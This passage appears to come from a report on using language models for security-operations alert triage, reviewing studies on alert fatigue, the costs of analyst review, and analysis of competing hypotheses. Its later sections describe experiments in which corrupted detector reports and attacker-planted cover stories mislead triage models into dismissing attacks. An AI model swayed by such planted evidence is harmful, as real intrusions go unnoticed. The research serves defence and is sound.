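### What "99% false positives" means

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 SOC practitioners and interviews with 21 from seven SOCs. Fourteen survey respondents agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming. The title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of alerts were false positives and that the team still had to look at them.

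When the researchers asked what analysts meant by a false positive, they found that most of the 99% were benign triggers, legitimate activity that a rule had correctly matched. One interviewee described getting many alerts about outdated versions of Java, which many companies knowingly keep. Another described a surge of network traffic that came from a new security tool. Nobody had told the SOC about the tool, and the networking team at the next desks couldn't explain the traffic either.

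A triage model could easily suggest that a newly installed tool caused that surge, but it couldn't confirm this without a record of the tool. It would probably escalate the alert, and an analyst would have to ask around. Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest giving the system access to records of changes, approved maintenance and the purpose of each account and machine. For benign triggers, such records may reduce false escalations more than further reasoning about the same logs.

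Interviewees also said that analysts at firms that monitor other companies' networks raise too many alarms with customers because they are afraid of missing something. Several people may therefore handle a model's false escalation before someone closes it.

This evidence reflects the opinions of a small sample of analysts, whom the researchers recruited through senior managers, so it can't show that false positives make analysts miss attacks. Alahmadi and colleagues describe a possible example. In 2013, before the retailer Target lost its customers' card data, a detection tool raised an alarm about the malware, and a SOC in Bangalore escalated it to one in Minneapolis, which took no action. Distrust of alarms may have been the reason, but a single case can't settle the question. They also cite earlier interviews by Kokulu and colleagues, in which participants did not regard false positives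 as a major problem.

### An experiment with false alarms

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested the effect directly. They recruited 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington through computing courses, mailing lists and the security office, and excluded one who failed an attention check. Each participant played a junior analyst and judged 50 alarms about "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. Participants could consult a guide to typical travel times and risky locations throughout. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a set with either 25 or 43 false alarms, gave no feedback and didn't reveal how reliable the alarms were.

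| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| Real attacks escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Precision of escalations, median | 80% | 33% |
| Precision of escalations, mean | 80% | 42% |
| Correct decisions, mean | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The differences in precision and time are statistically significant, and random assignment makes the mix of alarms the likely cause. However, precision fell mostly because the other group's set contained fewer attacks. The averages for the 50% group imply that its members escalated about a fifth of the false alarms. People who judged alarms equally well would have had a precision of about 39% on the other set. The actual mean was 42%, and both groups made the right decision about three-quarters of the time. The experiment therefore gives little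 reason to think that false alarms made anyone's judgement worse.

The effect on time matters more. Participants in the 86% group took 40% longer over the same number of alarms. Layman and Roden suggest that people check more carefully when a system seems unreliable, or that those who saw few real attacks never learned what one looks like. False alarms may also take longer to judge. If a false alarm took 24 seconds and a real one took 8, the higher share of false alarms would account for the whole difference, but the researchers did not report separate times.

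The groups didn't differ significantly in the share of real attacks they escalated, but the mean was nine percentage points lower in the 86% group. Each member of that group saw only seven real attacks, and an experiment this small could easily miss a real effect.

Even a modest drop in analysts' accuracy could cancel the benefit of better triage. Suppose analysts recognise 90% of the attacks that reach them. Raising triage recall from 95% to 100% would catch no more attacks overall if the extra workload lowered the analysts' own rate to 85.5%. The 90% figure is plausible. *SIR-Bench* (2026), which tests incident-response agents, puts experienced tier-2 analysts at 85–90% under time pressure, but doesn't name the data behind this range. It also estimates that they correctly reject 70–80% of false positives. If so, 20 to 30 of every 100 false escalations would lead to further unnecessary work.

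*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) reports a simulation of imperfect human review. The detectors caught 98.4% of attacks, and the analysts recognised 90% of the attacks they reviewed. When analysts could review only 12% of the alert volume, the system caught 97.1% of attacks and acted on 12.6% of harmless events. When they reviewed everything, false alarms fell to 0.7%, but detection fell to 88.5% because the analysts dismissed a tenth of the attacks the detectors had found. This result follows directly from the assumed accuracy, so it illustrates the problem but isn't evidence of how real analysts perform.

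### Trust and rarity

Layman and Roden also review older experiments on trust in alarms. In several, people who were told that an alarm system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time acted on its alarms about that often. When people couldn't check whether an alarm was real, they tended to act on every alarm or ignore them all. SOC analysts can usually check, so distrust is more likely to slow them down than to make them ignore every alert, at least until the queue grows too long for proper checks.

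The rarity of attacks has a separate effect on detection. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave people 300 emails to process in a simulated office job and made 1%, 5% or 20% of them attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, so each halving of the rate lowered accuracy by about the same amount. The researchers set the attack rate themselves, so this is causal evidence, but for an email task rather than alert triage. Layman and Roden suggest that they saw no clear drop in detection because 14% of the alarms in their harder set were real, and the effect may appear only when attacks are much rarer.

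Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox", in which software that blocks most attacks makes people more likely to miss the rest. A triage model usually raises the share of attacks in the analysts' queue, because it mainly removes harmless alerts. Even with a false-positive rate of 2%, attacks would make up 19% of escalations in the running example, close to the highest attack rate they tested.

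The rarity of attacks is a bigger problem for anyone who checks the alerts the model dismisses. In the running example, only about one in 4,000 of these is attack-related. An analyst who checked 100 a day would see an attack about nine times a year and might well overlook it when it appeared, especially since people tend to accept a model's "safe" verdict. A SOC therefore can't rely on human spot checks to catch attacks the model wrongly dismisses.

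### Burnout

Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues (2015), in *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout*, studied a corporate SOC for six months using anthropological methods. They concluded that burnout comes from vicious cycles among human, technical and managerial factors. In one cycle, managers don't trust inexperienced analysts with demanding work, so the analysts never develop the skills that would earn that trust. Their model of these cycles also fitted field notes from a university SOC.

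Burnout leads to poor judgements and high staff turnover, which a cost of $15 per review leaves out. But the study is observational and doesn't estimate how much burnout an extra hundred false escalations a day would cause. If Sundaramurthy and colleagues are right about the cycles, shortening the queue would help only partly, because an analyst who spends the day confirming a model's verdicts might have less to do and still learn very little.

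### Why some practitioners now prefer false alarms

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models, between January 2025 and April 2026. They found that as security operations centres delegate more decisions to models, practitioners worry less about false alarms and more about attacks that a trusted model lets through.

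Most interviewees wanted models to lean towards false positives and leave the final check to people. They reasoned that a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm, which is also the reasoning behind AIDA's prompts. But this assumes that analysts have time to review the false alarms. The interviewees also named time pressure and fatigue among the reasons people accept a model's output without checking it, and a model that leans towards false positives adds to both.

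These are also opinions, and Thurner and colleagues classify the preference for false positives as something participants envisioned rather than had tried. The participants already used language models and had volunteered to talk about them. The interviews are good evidence of what SOCs may ask vendors for, but they can't establish what the best balance is.

### Hours and dollars

Each extra point on the false-positive rate costs the SOC in the running example about 25 analyst hours, or $1,490, a day. Running AIDA instead of Direct-Prompt adds $930 a day in tokens, so a rise of just 0.62 points would cost as much in analyst time as the tokens do. The number of alerts hardly affects this figure, because both costs grow with it. Since nearly all alerts are harmless, the break-even rise is approximately

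$$\frac{\text{extra model cost per alert}}{\text{cost of one review}} = \frac{\$0.093}{\$15} \approx 0.62\%$$

Review times and wages vary much more than token counts. The table shows how many percentage points the false-positive rate could rise before the extra reviews cost more than the $930 spent on tokens.

| Minutes per review | $30 an hour | $60 an hour | $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.7 | 9.3 | 5.6 |
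| 5 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| 15 | 1.2 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| 30 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 60 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

At $60 an hour, the tokens cost more than a one-point rise only if an average review takes less than about nine minutes. The wages are assumptions, but the 15-minute review time has some support. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou (2026) timed themselves on real tickets while working as entry-level analysts at a university SOC. They averaged 15.9 minutes on the four tickets they investigated by hand before any model had analyzed them.

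The price of the model also matters. On GPT-6 Luna, the extra tokens cost about $52 a day, as much as three or four reviews, so almost any increase in false escalations would cost more. On GPT-6 Astra, they cost $5,200 a day, as much as a 3.5-point rise in the false escalation rate. Tokens may therefore be the main expense for a SOC that uses a frontier model for every alert.

The calculation also assumes that existing reviews take no longer when false alarms make up more of the queue, but Layman and Roden's results suggest that they might. Raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 2% would raise the share of false alarms in the queue from 68% to 81%, which lies between the two mixes they tested. If review time rose linearly between those mixes, each review would take about 11% longer, and the extra percentage point would add 32 hours of review a day instead of 25. This is a rough extrapolation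 from 20-second decisions by volunteers, but it shows that the simple estimate could be too low.

The same conversion works for the changes Tsegai and colleagues measured on ALERT-BENCH. The table assumes that the running example's harmless alerts would produce the same error rates as the 1,022 harmless alerts in the benchmark.

| Change | False escalations on ALERT-BENCH | Change in false-positive rate | Analyst hours a day | Analyst cost a day |
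|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding Self-Refine's review | 8 → 65 | +5.6 points | +139 | +$8,320 |
| Adding CoVe's review | 16 → 69 | +5.2 points | +129 | +$7,740 |
| Replacing Direct-Prompt with AIDA | 1 → 12 | +1.1 points | +27 | +$1,610 |
| Adding AIDA's critic and judge to its investigator | 43 → 12 | −3.0 points | −75 | −$4,530 |

Both kinds of same-context review would cost several times as much in analyst time as AIDA's whole token bill. AIDA's critic and judge add about $970 a day in tokens but would save more than that in analyst time. A cost estimate that covers only tokens would leave out this saving and show all of these procedures as added costs.

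Replacing Direct-Prompt with AIDA would add $930 a day in token costs and $1,610 a day in false escalation costs. AIDA would also catch about 19 more attack-related alerts a day, and reviewing them would cost another $280 in analyst time. At ALERT-BENCH's error rates, the total comes to roughly $150 for each additional attack-related alert caught.

### Could a list of tested alternatives shorten the review?

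The extra tokens could plausibly save analysts some time. An analyst who receives an escalation normally has to think of harmless explanations and check them. If the model has already tested the obvious ones and written down the evidence, the analyst could verify that work instead of starting from scratch. For the burst of mail logins, a note that the account's device had no dropped connections that day would save the analyst a search.

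Running AIDA on every alert costs $930 a day in tokens. With 147 escalations a day, each review would have to be 6.3 minutes shorter to recover that. If the extra reasoning also raised the false-positive rate by one percentage point, the average review would have to fall from 15 minutes to about 5 to cover both the tokens and the added reviews. On GPT-6 Luna, saving 21 seconds per review would pay for the tokens if false escalations stayed the same.

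Banstola and colleagues provide the closest measurement. They built an agent that gathers evidence for a ticket and drafts a report with a verdict, its reasoning and recommended actions. Two of the researchers handled eight tickets, working through each ticket once by hand and once with the agent, and alternated which came first. The agent saved time on seven of the eight. Familiarity with the ticket helped on the second attempt, so the fairest comparison uses only first attempts, which averaged 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 with the agent.

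That saving almost covers the cost of the tokens, but it came from an agent that collected evidence from several tools and had no step for testing rival explanations. A simpler triage procedure could produce a similar report, so a list of alternative explanations would have to save time beyond what such a report saves. Each group also had only four tickets, the tickets differed between groups, and the researchers were timing their own system.

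A longer report could slow the analyst down. In *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 892 posts about language models from cybersecurity forums on Reddit. Practitioners reported real efficiency gains but also complained about having to verify the models' output. Three rival explanations give an analyst more claims to verify than one does. Some of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees worried instead that a convincing explanation would lead the analyst to skip verification. That would make reviews shorter but less accurate.

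None of these studies measured how a written list of tested alternatives affects review time. Tsegai and colleagues leave to future work how AIDA's investigation record affects review effort and the rate at which analysts overrule the verdict. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes a related trial with 25 students and 15 practitioners to test whether better confidence signals improve triage, but the trial was postponed for lack of resources and ethical approval. A SOC could run a simple test of the list by including it in a random half of its escalations and comparing review times and errors.

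### From raw alarms to filtered ones

Most of the evidence on alert fatigue concerns alarms that come straight from detection rules. Analysts who receive alerts filtered by a triage model see a different queue, which may worsen fatigue in some ways and ease it in others.

Attacks are more common in a filtered queue. Layman and Roden cite an experiment by Dutt and colleagues (2012) in which people practised on alarms that were real 52% or 12% of the time, then judged a set in which 32% were real. Those who had practised on the 52% mix caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms. Filtering might therefore train better analysts, and extra false escalations would weaken that benefit.

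On the other hand, the harmless alerts that remain are probably harder to judge, because the model has already dismissed the obvious ones. One of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees described a model that kept flagging nightly backups, because large encrypted transfers at night resemble data theft. An analyst who knows the backup schedule can close such an alert in seconds, but one who doesn't may need much longer than the average for raw alerts. The 15 minutes in the running example could therefore be too low for filtered alerts, even if it is right for unfiltered ones.

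Filtering could also weaken the knowledge that analysts need for these harder cases. Interviewees told Alahmadi and colleagues that judging alarms depends on knowing what is normal in the organisation, which analysts learn through experience. Analysts who rarely see routine alerts may learn it more slowly.

Analysts may also trust a language model differently from a detection rule. A rule raises the same alarm every time, so analysts learn which rules to ignore. A language model writes a new argument for each escalation, and a fluent argument may persuade an analyst that a harmless alert is an attack. Analysts could also take longer to notice that the model keeps making the same mistake in different words.

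Field evidence on these questions is scarce. Ndichu and colleagues sorted the 87 core studies in their survey by strength of evidence and found that only a small subset had tested a system in production or with working analysts. Until someone runs Layman and Roden's experiment on model-filtered alerts, security teams can plan more reliably around the extra hours analysts will work than around any estimate of how many attacks they will miss when tired.

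## Does it protect against misleading evidence?

Reconsidering planted or corrupted evidence does little to correct a verdict, but checking it against something the attacker can't alter can help a great deal. In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, Zhang (2026) gave small language models the reports of four attack detectors, three of them corrupted. The models were right at most 13% of the time on their own, but at least 84% of the time when they also saw a check against the raw network data. Experiments on people give little support for the full ACH matrix, though none tested it against deliberate deception.

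### Heuer's matrix in the hands of analysts

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, recruited 50 analysts in training at a UK intelligence organisation. A randomly chosen half had to use analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) after half a day of training in it. The others worked however they liked.

The analysts had to decide which of four imaginary tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 features were in each tribe, and which of those features the man had. Bayes' rule gave a 46% chance that he was a Conda, 31% a Dengo, 15% a Bango and 8% an Acanda.

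| | ACH | No set method |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered how well each item separates the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Ranked two or more tribes as equally likely | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Guessing would have been right a quarter of the time, so neither group did well. An experiment this small could miss a moderate benefit, but the task shows why the matrix has trouble. An analyst who weighed all 12 features perfectly but ignored the population shares would have chosen the Acanda, who make up only 5% of the population and are the least likely tribe. Counting contradictions doesn't help either. If a feature contradicts a tribe when fewer than half of its members match the man, the Acanda, Bango and Conda have five contradictions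 each and the Dengo have seven. The count therefore can't identify the right tribe, and it ranks the second most likely one last.

Only five of the 25 ACH analysts followed the rule of counting only contradictions, and most also counted supporting evidence. A language model might follow the rule more faithfully, but doing so on this task would produce a three-way tie between hypotheses.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, analysed other answers from the same experiment. ACH users were much better at rating how useful each feature was, with an average correlation of 0.68 between their ratings and a mathematical measure of usefulness, against 0.17 for the other group. Their probability estimates were off by an average of 26 percentage points, against 21 for the other group, but this difference is not statistically significant. ACH seems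 to have helped people see which evidence mattered, but not to combine that evidence into more accurate probabilities.

The scoring may be part of the reason. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, analysts who agree about the evidence favour different hypotheses because they draw the line between "inconsistent" and "highly inconsistent" in different places. They agree that five weak items contradict hypothesis A and three stronger items contradict hypothesis B. An analyst who marks the stronger items "highly inconsistent", worth two points each, counts five points against A and six against B, and so favours A. One who marks them "inconsistent", worth one point each, counts five against A and three against B, and so favours B.

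An older, more favourable result comes from *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004), which found that ACH reduced confirmation bias, but only in people with no professional experience of analysis. The experiment had just 24 participants, and the experienced ones showed less bias to begin with.

### Evidence of doubtful quality

In the tribe task, analysts were told that a truth serum had made the man's answers reliable. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used evidence that might be wrong. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether the suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case had a background check and two informants, with ratings of each informant's reliability and the claim's credibility.

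The cases had no right answer, so Karvetski and Mandel tested whether people's judgments were coherent. They checked, for example, whether the probabilities of the two explanations added up to 100% and whether people judged mirror-image cases alike. ACH did not make the judgments more coherent. They also cite an experiment by Whitesmith (2019) in which ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people saw the evidence.

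Participants in the graffiti experiment received ratings of how far to trust each source, so they did not have to work out that one was lying. In the version of ACH they used, a strong contradiction scored four points if its credibility and relevance were both high, and one point if both were low. An attacker who planted four weak notes, each seeming to contradict an intrusion, could therefore cancel out one solid sign of it.

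*The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) reports the newest human test, in which 159 people with knowledge of credibility assessment were asked to act as expert witnesses in a child sexual abuse case. Those working for the defence put more weight on evidence against the child's statement than those working for the accessory prosecution. Using the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did not significantly change this difference or the participants' credibility ratings. The comparison group followed standard German practice, which already includes considering alternative hypotheses, so the result is stronger evidence against the ACH matrix than against considering alternatives.

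Simpler versions have mixed results. In earlier experiments by Sauerland and colleagues, as described by Otzipka and Volbert, telling participants to consider information on both sides did not reduce the bias, and neither did giving them three alternative scenarios. But Dhami and colleagues cite several studies in which some form of "consider the opposite" did reduce confirmation bias. One of these asked people to imagine how they would have reacted if the same evidence had pointed the other way. A short prompt of that kind uses far fewer tokens than a matrix, and the studies of people give no reason to expect the matrix to do better.

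### When the detectors are wrong

Zhang's experiment is closer to triage. It used a public recording of laboratory network traffic from 2017, in which each connection was either benign or one of five kinds of attack. Four detectors labelled every connection. Two were highly accurate machine-learning classifiers, one was a small set of rules that stood in for a signature-based detector, and one was weaker and could only label connections as benign or anomalous.

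Zhang then made one, two or three of the detectors report the same wrong label. These detectors reported attacks as benign and benign connections as a randomly chosen attack. The false reports contained no instructions to the model, so a defence that looks for hidden instructions would not have detected them.

The main models were Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, both small enough to run on a laptop. They received the label and confidence that each detector reported, then either classified the traffic or abstained, which would send the case to an analyst. The table shows accuracy, with abstentions counted as errors. The ranges cover two kinds of fault, one that affected the same detectors throughout and one that moved between detectors.

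| Procedure | None corrupted | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, direct answer | 100% | 64–72% | 29–34% | 7–8% |
| Qwen, step-by-step reasoning | 100% | 69% | 32–39% | 10–13% |
| Llama, direct answer | 97% | 50–54% | 16–21% | 0% |
| Llama, step-by-step reasoning | 99% | 86–88% | 35–42% | 2% |
| Qwen with independent check | 100% | 100% | 91–92% | 87–88% |
| Llama with independent check | 100% | 100% | 89–90% | 84% |
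| Fixed rule with independent check | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80–83% |

Step-by-step reasoning helped Llama a lot when one detector was corrupted. When three were corrupted, it made both models more likely to adopt the false label (50–61% of connections, compared with 39–52% when they answered directly). The explanations suggest why. When the models adopted a false label, 95% of their explanations cited how many detectors agreed, which the corruption controlled.

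With one or two corrupted detectors, the models abstained more often than they accepted the false label. They also abstained when no detector was corrupted. On 300 such connections where the detectors disagreed, Llama, answering directly, abstained 63% of the time and was right on almost all the rest, for an accuracy of 37%. Step-by-step reasoning lowered its accuracy to 23%, while a vote weighted by each detector's past accuracy was right at least 99% of the time. Zhang estimates that a model used this way would escalate about 2,400 easily resolved connections a day on this traffic. At the running example's $15 each, these reviews would cost $36,000 a day.

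A single corrupted detector could also cause abstentions just by reporting high confidence. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen abstained on 1% of connections when the detector reported 50% confidence in its wrong label, and on 13% when it reported 99%. A Qwen model twice the size abstained more at every confidence level. An attacker who can't get an attack dismissed might therefore still fill the analysts' queue with abstentions.

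### Testing the rival labels

Zhang's remedy was a check that the corrupted detectors had no way to influence. It compares a connection's raw measurements with those of known connections of each type. The trust score for connection x and type y is

$$T(x,y) = \frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest known connection of any other type}}{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest known connection of type } y}$$

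A score above 1 means that the connection looks more like type y than like anything else.

Suppose three corrupted detectors call a flooding attack benign and a fourth identifies it correctly. A majority vote would label the attack benign. If the nearest known flooding attack is at a distance of 2 and the nearest harmless connection is at a distance of 6, with every other type further away, flooding scores 3 and "benign" scores one-third. The check therefore favours flooding, however many detectors report the wrong label.

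How the check was used also mattered. When Zhang added it to the weighted vote as a fifth voter, accuracy with three corrupted detectors was only 53–54%, because the false reports could outvote it. When the check instead tested the leading labels, the false reports could make a label a candidate but couldn't help it pass the test.

The right label still had to be among those tested, because a check can't confirm an explanation that the system has already discarded. An earlier version of Zhang's system gave more weight to detectors that seemed reliable, and it estimated reliability partly from how well the detectors agreed. When two detectors were persistently wrong in the same way, the system gave them more weight, and the right label was one of the two it tested on only 60% of connections, compared with 99.5% when the detectors were weighted equally. This is some of the best support for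 continuing to consider alternative explanations.

However, the nearest known connection had the right label for every connection in the main test, so the most accurate procedure on this data would have been to use that label and ignore all four detectors. Zhang divided the connections at random between the reference set and the test, so both contained traffic from the same attacks, which makes matching much easier than it would be for new attacks. Five-sixths of the test connections were attacks, a far higher share than in a real alert queue. The experiment shows how to use a good independent source, but a SOC may not have one this accurate.

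### Why a fixed rule often did better

Once the check was available, software could apply it without a language model. Zhang's fixed rule chose whichever of the two leading labels had the higher trust score, and abstained if that score wasn't above 1. With two corrupted detectors, the rule made no mistakes, while the models were right 89–92% of the time.

The models sometimes abstained unnecessarily, and Llama in particular misread the check. Across the tests, the models adopted a false label 100 times despite having the check, and Llama accounted for 94 of these. The check pointed to the right answer every time. The models cited it in 91% of the explanations, typically as support for the wrong label.

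Giving the models more information made this worse. In a trial run with three corrupted detectors, Zhang showed them a combined probability calculated from the detectors' reports, and they followed the false majority on nearly every connection. The probability came from the same corrupted reports, although it looked like an independent summary. A matrix total or confidence score could mislead a triage model in the same way if its inputs included planted evidence.

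When three detectors were corrupted, the models did slightly better than the rule because the rule abstained when neither leading label passed. Qwen scored four to eight percentage points higher than the rule, but only the larger gain was statistically significant. Stronger models might misread the check less often, but Zhang tested no models with more than 14 billion parameters.

### When the independent evidence is wrong

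Zhang then gave wrong labels to between 5% and 30% of the known connections that the check relied on. The nearest known connection had the right label only 90% of the time when 5% of the labels were wrong, and 59% of the time when 30% were wrong.

When at most one detector was corrupted, the system's accuracy fell as the check's accuracy fell, even if all four detectors were uncorrupted and correct. Using the check as a fifth voter instead gave at least 98% accuracy, because the detectors could outvote its mistakes. With three corrupted detectors, the models that used the check to test labels did better than the five-way vote. They were right 52–81% of the time, compared with 7–27% for the vote.

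The better design therefore depends on how often the detectors fail together. At the lowest level of error, testing the labels lowers accuracy by about 8 to 10 points when the detectors are uncorrupted and raises it by about 54 when three are corrupted, so three detectors would have to be corrupted around 15% of the time for testing to be more accurate overall. A SOC that worries about rare but damaging intrusions might accept the loss of accuracy, but it should first find out how accurate its independent source is.

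The fixed rule also failed more safely than Qwen. When the check was wrong, the rule abstained 87–92% of the time, which would leave the decision to an analyst, whereas Qwen nearly always accepted the wrong answer.

### What the check costs

Zhang's software called the model only when the detectors disagreed enough or the check contradicted their vote. It did so for 0.7% of connections when no detector was corrupted, 54% when one was, and all of them when two or more were. Each call was longer than a call without the check, at about 580 input tokens instead of 300, and took 3.4 seconds on a laptop instead of 2.3. Averaged over all connections, the model calls cost:

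| Corrupted detectors | Input tokens, with check | Input tokens, model always called | Seconds, with check | Seconds, model always called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 300 | 0.02 | 2.3 |
| One | 313 | 300 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Two or three | 580 | 300 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Selective checking uses almost no compute on an ordinary day, but about twice as much as an always-on model when most of the evidence is bad. A SOC that plans its capacity for ordinary days would therefore run short during an attack on its detectors. It could avoid most of this shortfall by using the fixed rule, which needs no model calls.

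### Cover stories in the fields a model reads

Canale tested cover stories instead of wrong labels and placed them in fields that a simulated attacker could write to. The triage model's instructions were to treat every field as untrusted.

The model lost more attacks when attackers used cover stories than the 31–44% it lost without them. An attack counted as lost only if no alert about it was left. A policy that limited when the model could close an alert recovered about a third of the lost attacks, but attackers who adapted their cover stories could still get past it. The simulation recorded every layer of the network and kept the links between systems intact, so a real triage model would often have less evidence against a false explanation.

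The results suggest that telling a model to be suspicious is not enough. A general warning applies equally to true and false notes, so it doesn't help the model tell them apart. If the model discounts every note, it will escalate more harmless activity. If it accepts the plausible ones, a careful attacker can mislead it by writing a plausible note.

### Thinking again or looking again

Suppose the account with the burst of mail logins carries the note from the earlier example, "new sync script, approved by IT", and the chance of theft is 0.5%. Rereading the note adds no evidence, however many times a model does it, so the correct probability is still 0.5%.

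Suppose the model searches a list of approved scripts on a system that the thief probably can't reach. A genuine script appears there 95% of the time and a thief's 1% of the time. If the script is missing, the odds of theft rise by a factor of 0.99/0.05, or about 20, which raises the probability of theft from 0.5% to 9%. If the script is listed, the probability falls to about 0.005%. At $15 per review, escalating the alert when the script is missing is worthwhile if an undetected theft would cost more than about $170.

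Running another search needn't cost much more than having a critic reread the existing evidence. In the earlier example of an agent that had made five searches, having a critic reread everything took 3,500 input tokens. A sixth search would take 4,000, because the model has to read another 500-token result. At GPT-4.1's prices, those extra 500 tokens cost a tenth of a cent.

Reconsidering the same evidence can still help when the evidence is genuine but the model has misread it, as when AIDA's critic noticed that the label on the mail logins was uninformative. ALERT-BENCH contained no planted evidence, so it's unclear how the critic would respond to convincing false evidence. Since the critic can't run searches, it would have to notice that the note needed checking and persuade the judge to send the investigator back for more evidence.

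Considering rival explanations could help here because it would give the model a reason to look for the script in the approved list. The benefit would come from the searches that the alternatives prompt. Whether a record is independent depends on what the attacker can change. A corrupted detector could not alter Zhang's raw measurements, but an attacker who shaped the traffic itself could, and a thief with administrator rights might be able to edit the list of scripts.

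None of these studies tested ACH-style prompting on alert triage with planted evidence. The human experiments involved no deception, Zhang's models did not have to build and test a set of explanations, and Canale's cover-story test did not compare forms of alternative-hypothesis reasoning. A direct test would run the same alerts while varying whether there was a cover story, whether the model had to list rival explanations, and whether it could search a record the attacker couldn't edit. If the list helped only when the model could search that record, a SOC would know to adopt both or neither.

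## Where in the pipeline is it worth paying for?

The extra reasoning is most clearly worth paying for just before an alert goes to an analyst or software isolates a machine, because the verdicts that lead to these actions are few and often wrong. It costs far too much on raw events. It is worth paying for on only a selected minority of dismissals, such as those that rest on text an attacker could have written. Most of the dollar figures behind these conclusions come from applying ALERT-BENCH's error counts to the running example, and no SOC has measured them.

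### A rule for deciding

Challenging a verdict can fix a mistake or create one. It pays when

$$P(\text{wrong}) \times P(\text{corrected}) \times C_{\text{old}} \;-\; P(\text{right}) \times P(\text{broken}) \times C_{\text{new}} \;>\; \text{cost of the challenge}$$

P(wrong) and P(right) are the chances that the verdict is wrong or right before the challenge. P(corrected) is the share of wrong verdicts that the challenge corrects, and P(broken) is the share of right verdicts that it makes wrong. C_old is the cost of the error the challenge removes, and C_new is the cost of the error it creates. The right-hand side covers tokens and any harm from the delay.

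Challenging a dismissal can catch an attack that would otherwise be missed, at the risk of an unnecessary $15 review. If the system challenges an escalation instead, it may save the $15 but risks missing an attack.

To estimate P(wrong) for escalations, a SOC can compare the model's verdicts with analysts' decisions, though a disagreement doesn't always mean the model was wrong. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), an AI assistant in a working SOC called seven tickets malicious that analysts closed as benign. Only one was a clear mistake by the assistant. In some of the others, analysts closed the ticket because the network had already dropped the traffic. To estimate P(wrong) for dismissals, a SOC has to audit closed alerts or replay known attacks.

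P(wrong) also varies with the kind of alert. The agent in *SIR-Bench* escalated 39% of the harmless brute-force alerts and missed 0.7% of the real ones. For misconfigurations, it escalated 17% of the harmless alerts and missed 6% of the real ones. Challenging the agent's escalations would therefore give it more mistakes to correct among brute-force alerts, while challenging its dismissals would give it more to correct among misconfigurations.

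**P(corrected) and P(broken).** *Correction and Corruption* (2026) describes a paired audit, which compares verdicts on the same cases before and after a review step and counts corrections and new errors separately. The counts that Tsegai and colleagues published allow the same calculation for ALERT-BENCH:

| Review | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts broken |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 16 of 117 (14%) | 79 of 1,130 (7%) |
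| CoVe | 25 of 120 (21%) | 132 of 1,127 (12%) |
| AIDA's critic and judge | 31 of 50 (62%) | 0 of 1,197 |

Self-Refine corrected one in seven wrong verdicts, but there were almost ten times as many right verdicts that it could make wrong. The rates at which self-review corrects wrong answers and spoils right ones don't carry over from one task to another. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), self-review improved results overall, but the share of answers it changed from right to wrong was at most 2.1% on a task with easily verified solutions and up to 13.25% on harder reasoning benchmarks. Triage verdicts are not easy to verify, so a SOC should measure both rates on its own alerts.

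Closing one attack-related alert does little harm if another alert from the same attack reaches an analyst in time. The expected harm from a wrong dismissal is therefore the expected damage from the attack multiplied by the chance that nothing else reveals it. Canale's experiments show that this chance depends heavily on the design of the pipeline.

### From 422,509 events to 85 alerts

Canale simulated an organisation of 200 people with infrastructure modelled on what Google has published about its own. The simulation had 35 log sources and 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembled attacks, such as nightly backups and engineers using emergency access during an incident. In the runs that tested language models, the logs contained 422,509 events a day. Detectors turned these into 4,732 signals, which a further step combined into 85 alerts. Only those alerts, equal to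 0.02% of the events, went to a model.

The combining step keeps a risk score between 0 and 1 for each person, device or service. When a signal arrives with weight w, the risk r becomes

$$r \leftarrow 1-(1-r)(1-w), \qquad w=\frac{s}{1+f/10}$$

where s is the signal's own score and f is the number of times a day that its rule fires. A signal with a score of 0.9 has a weight of 0.82 if its rule fires once a day and 0.08 if it fires 100 times. Two signals with a weight of 0.5 raise the risk from 0 to 0.75, above the alert threshold of 0.7. The risk halves every six hours, so old signals soon stop counting.

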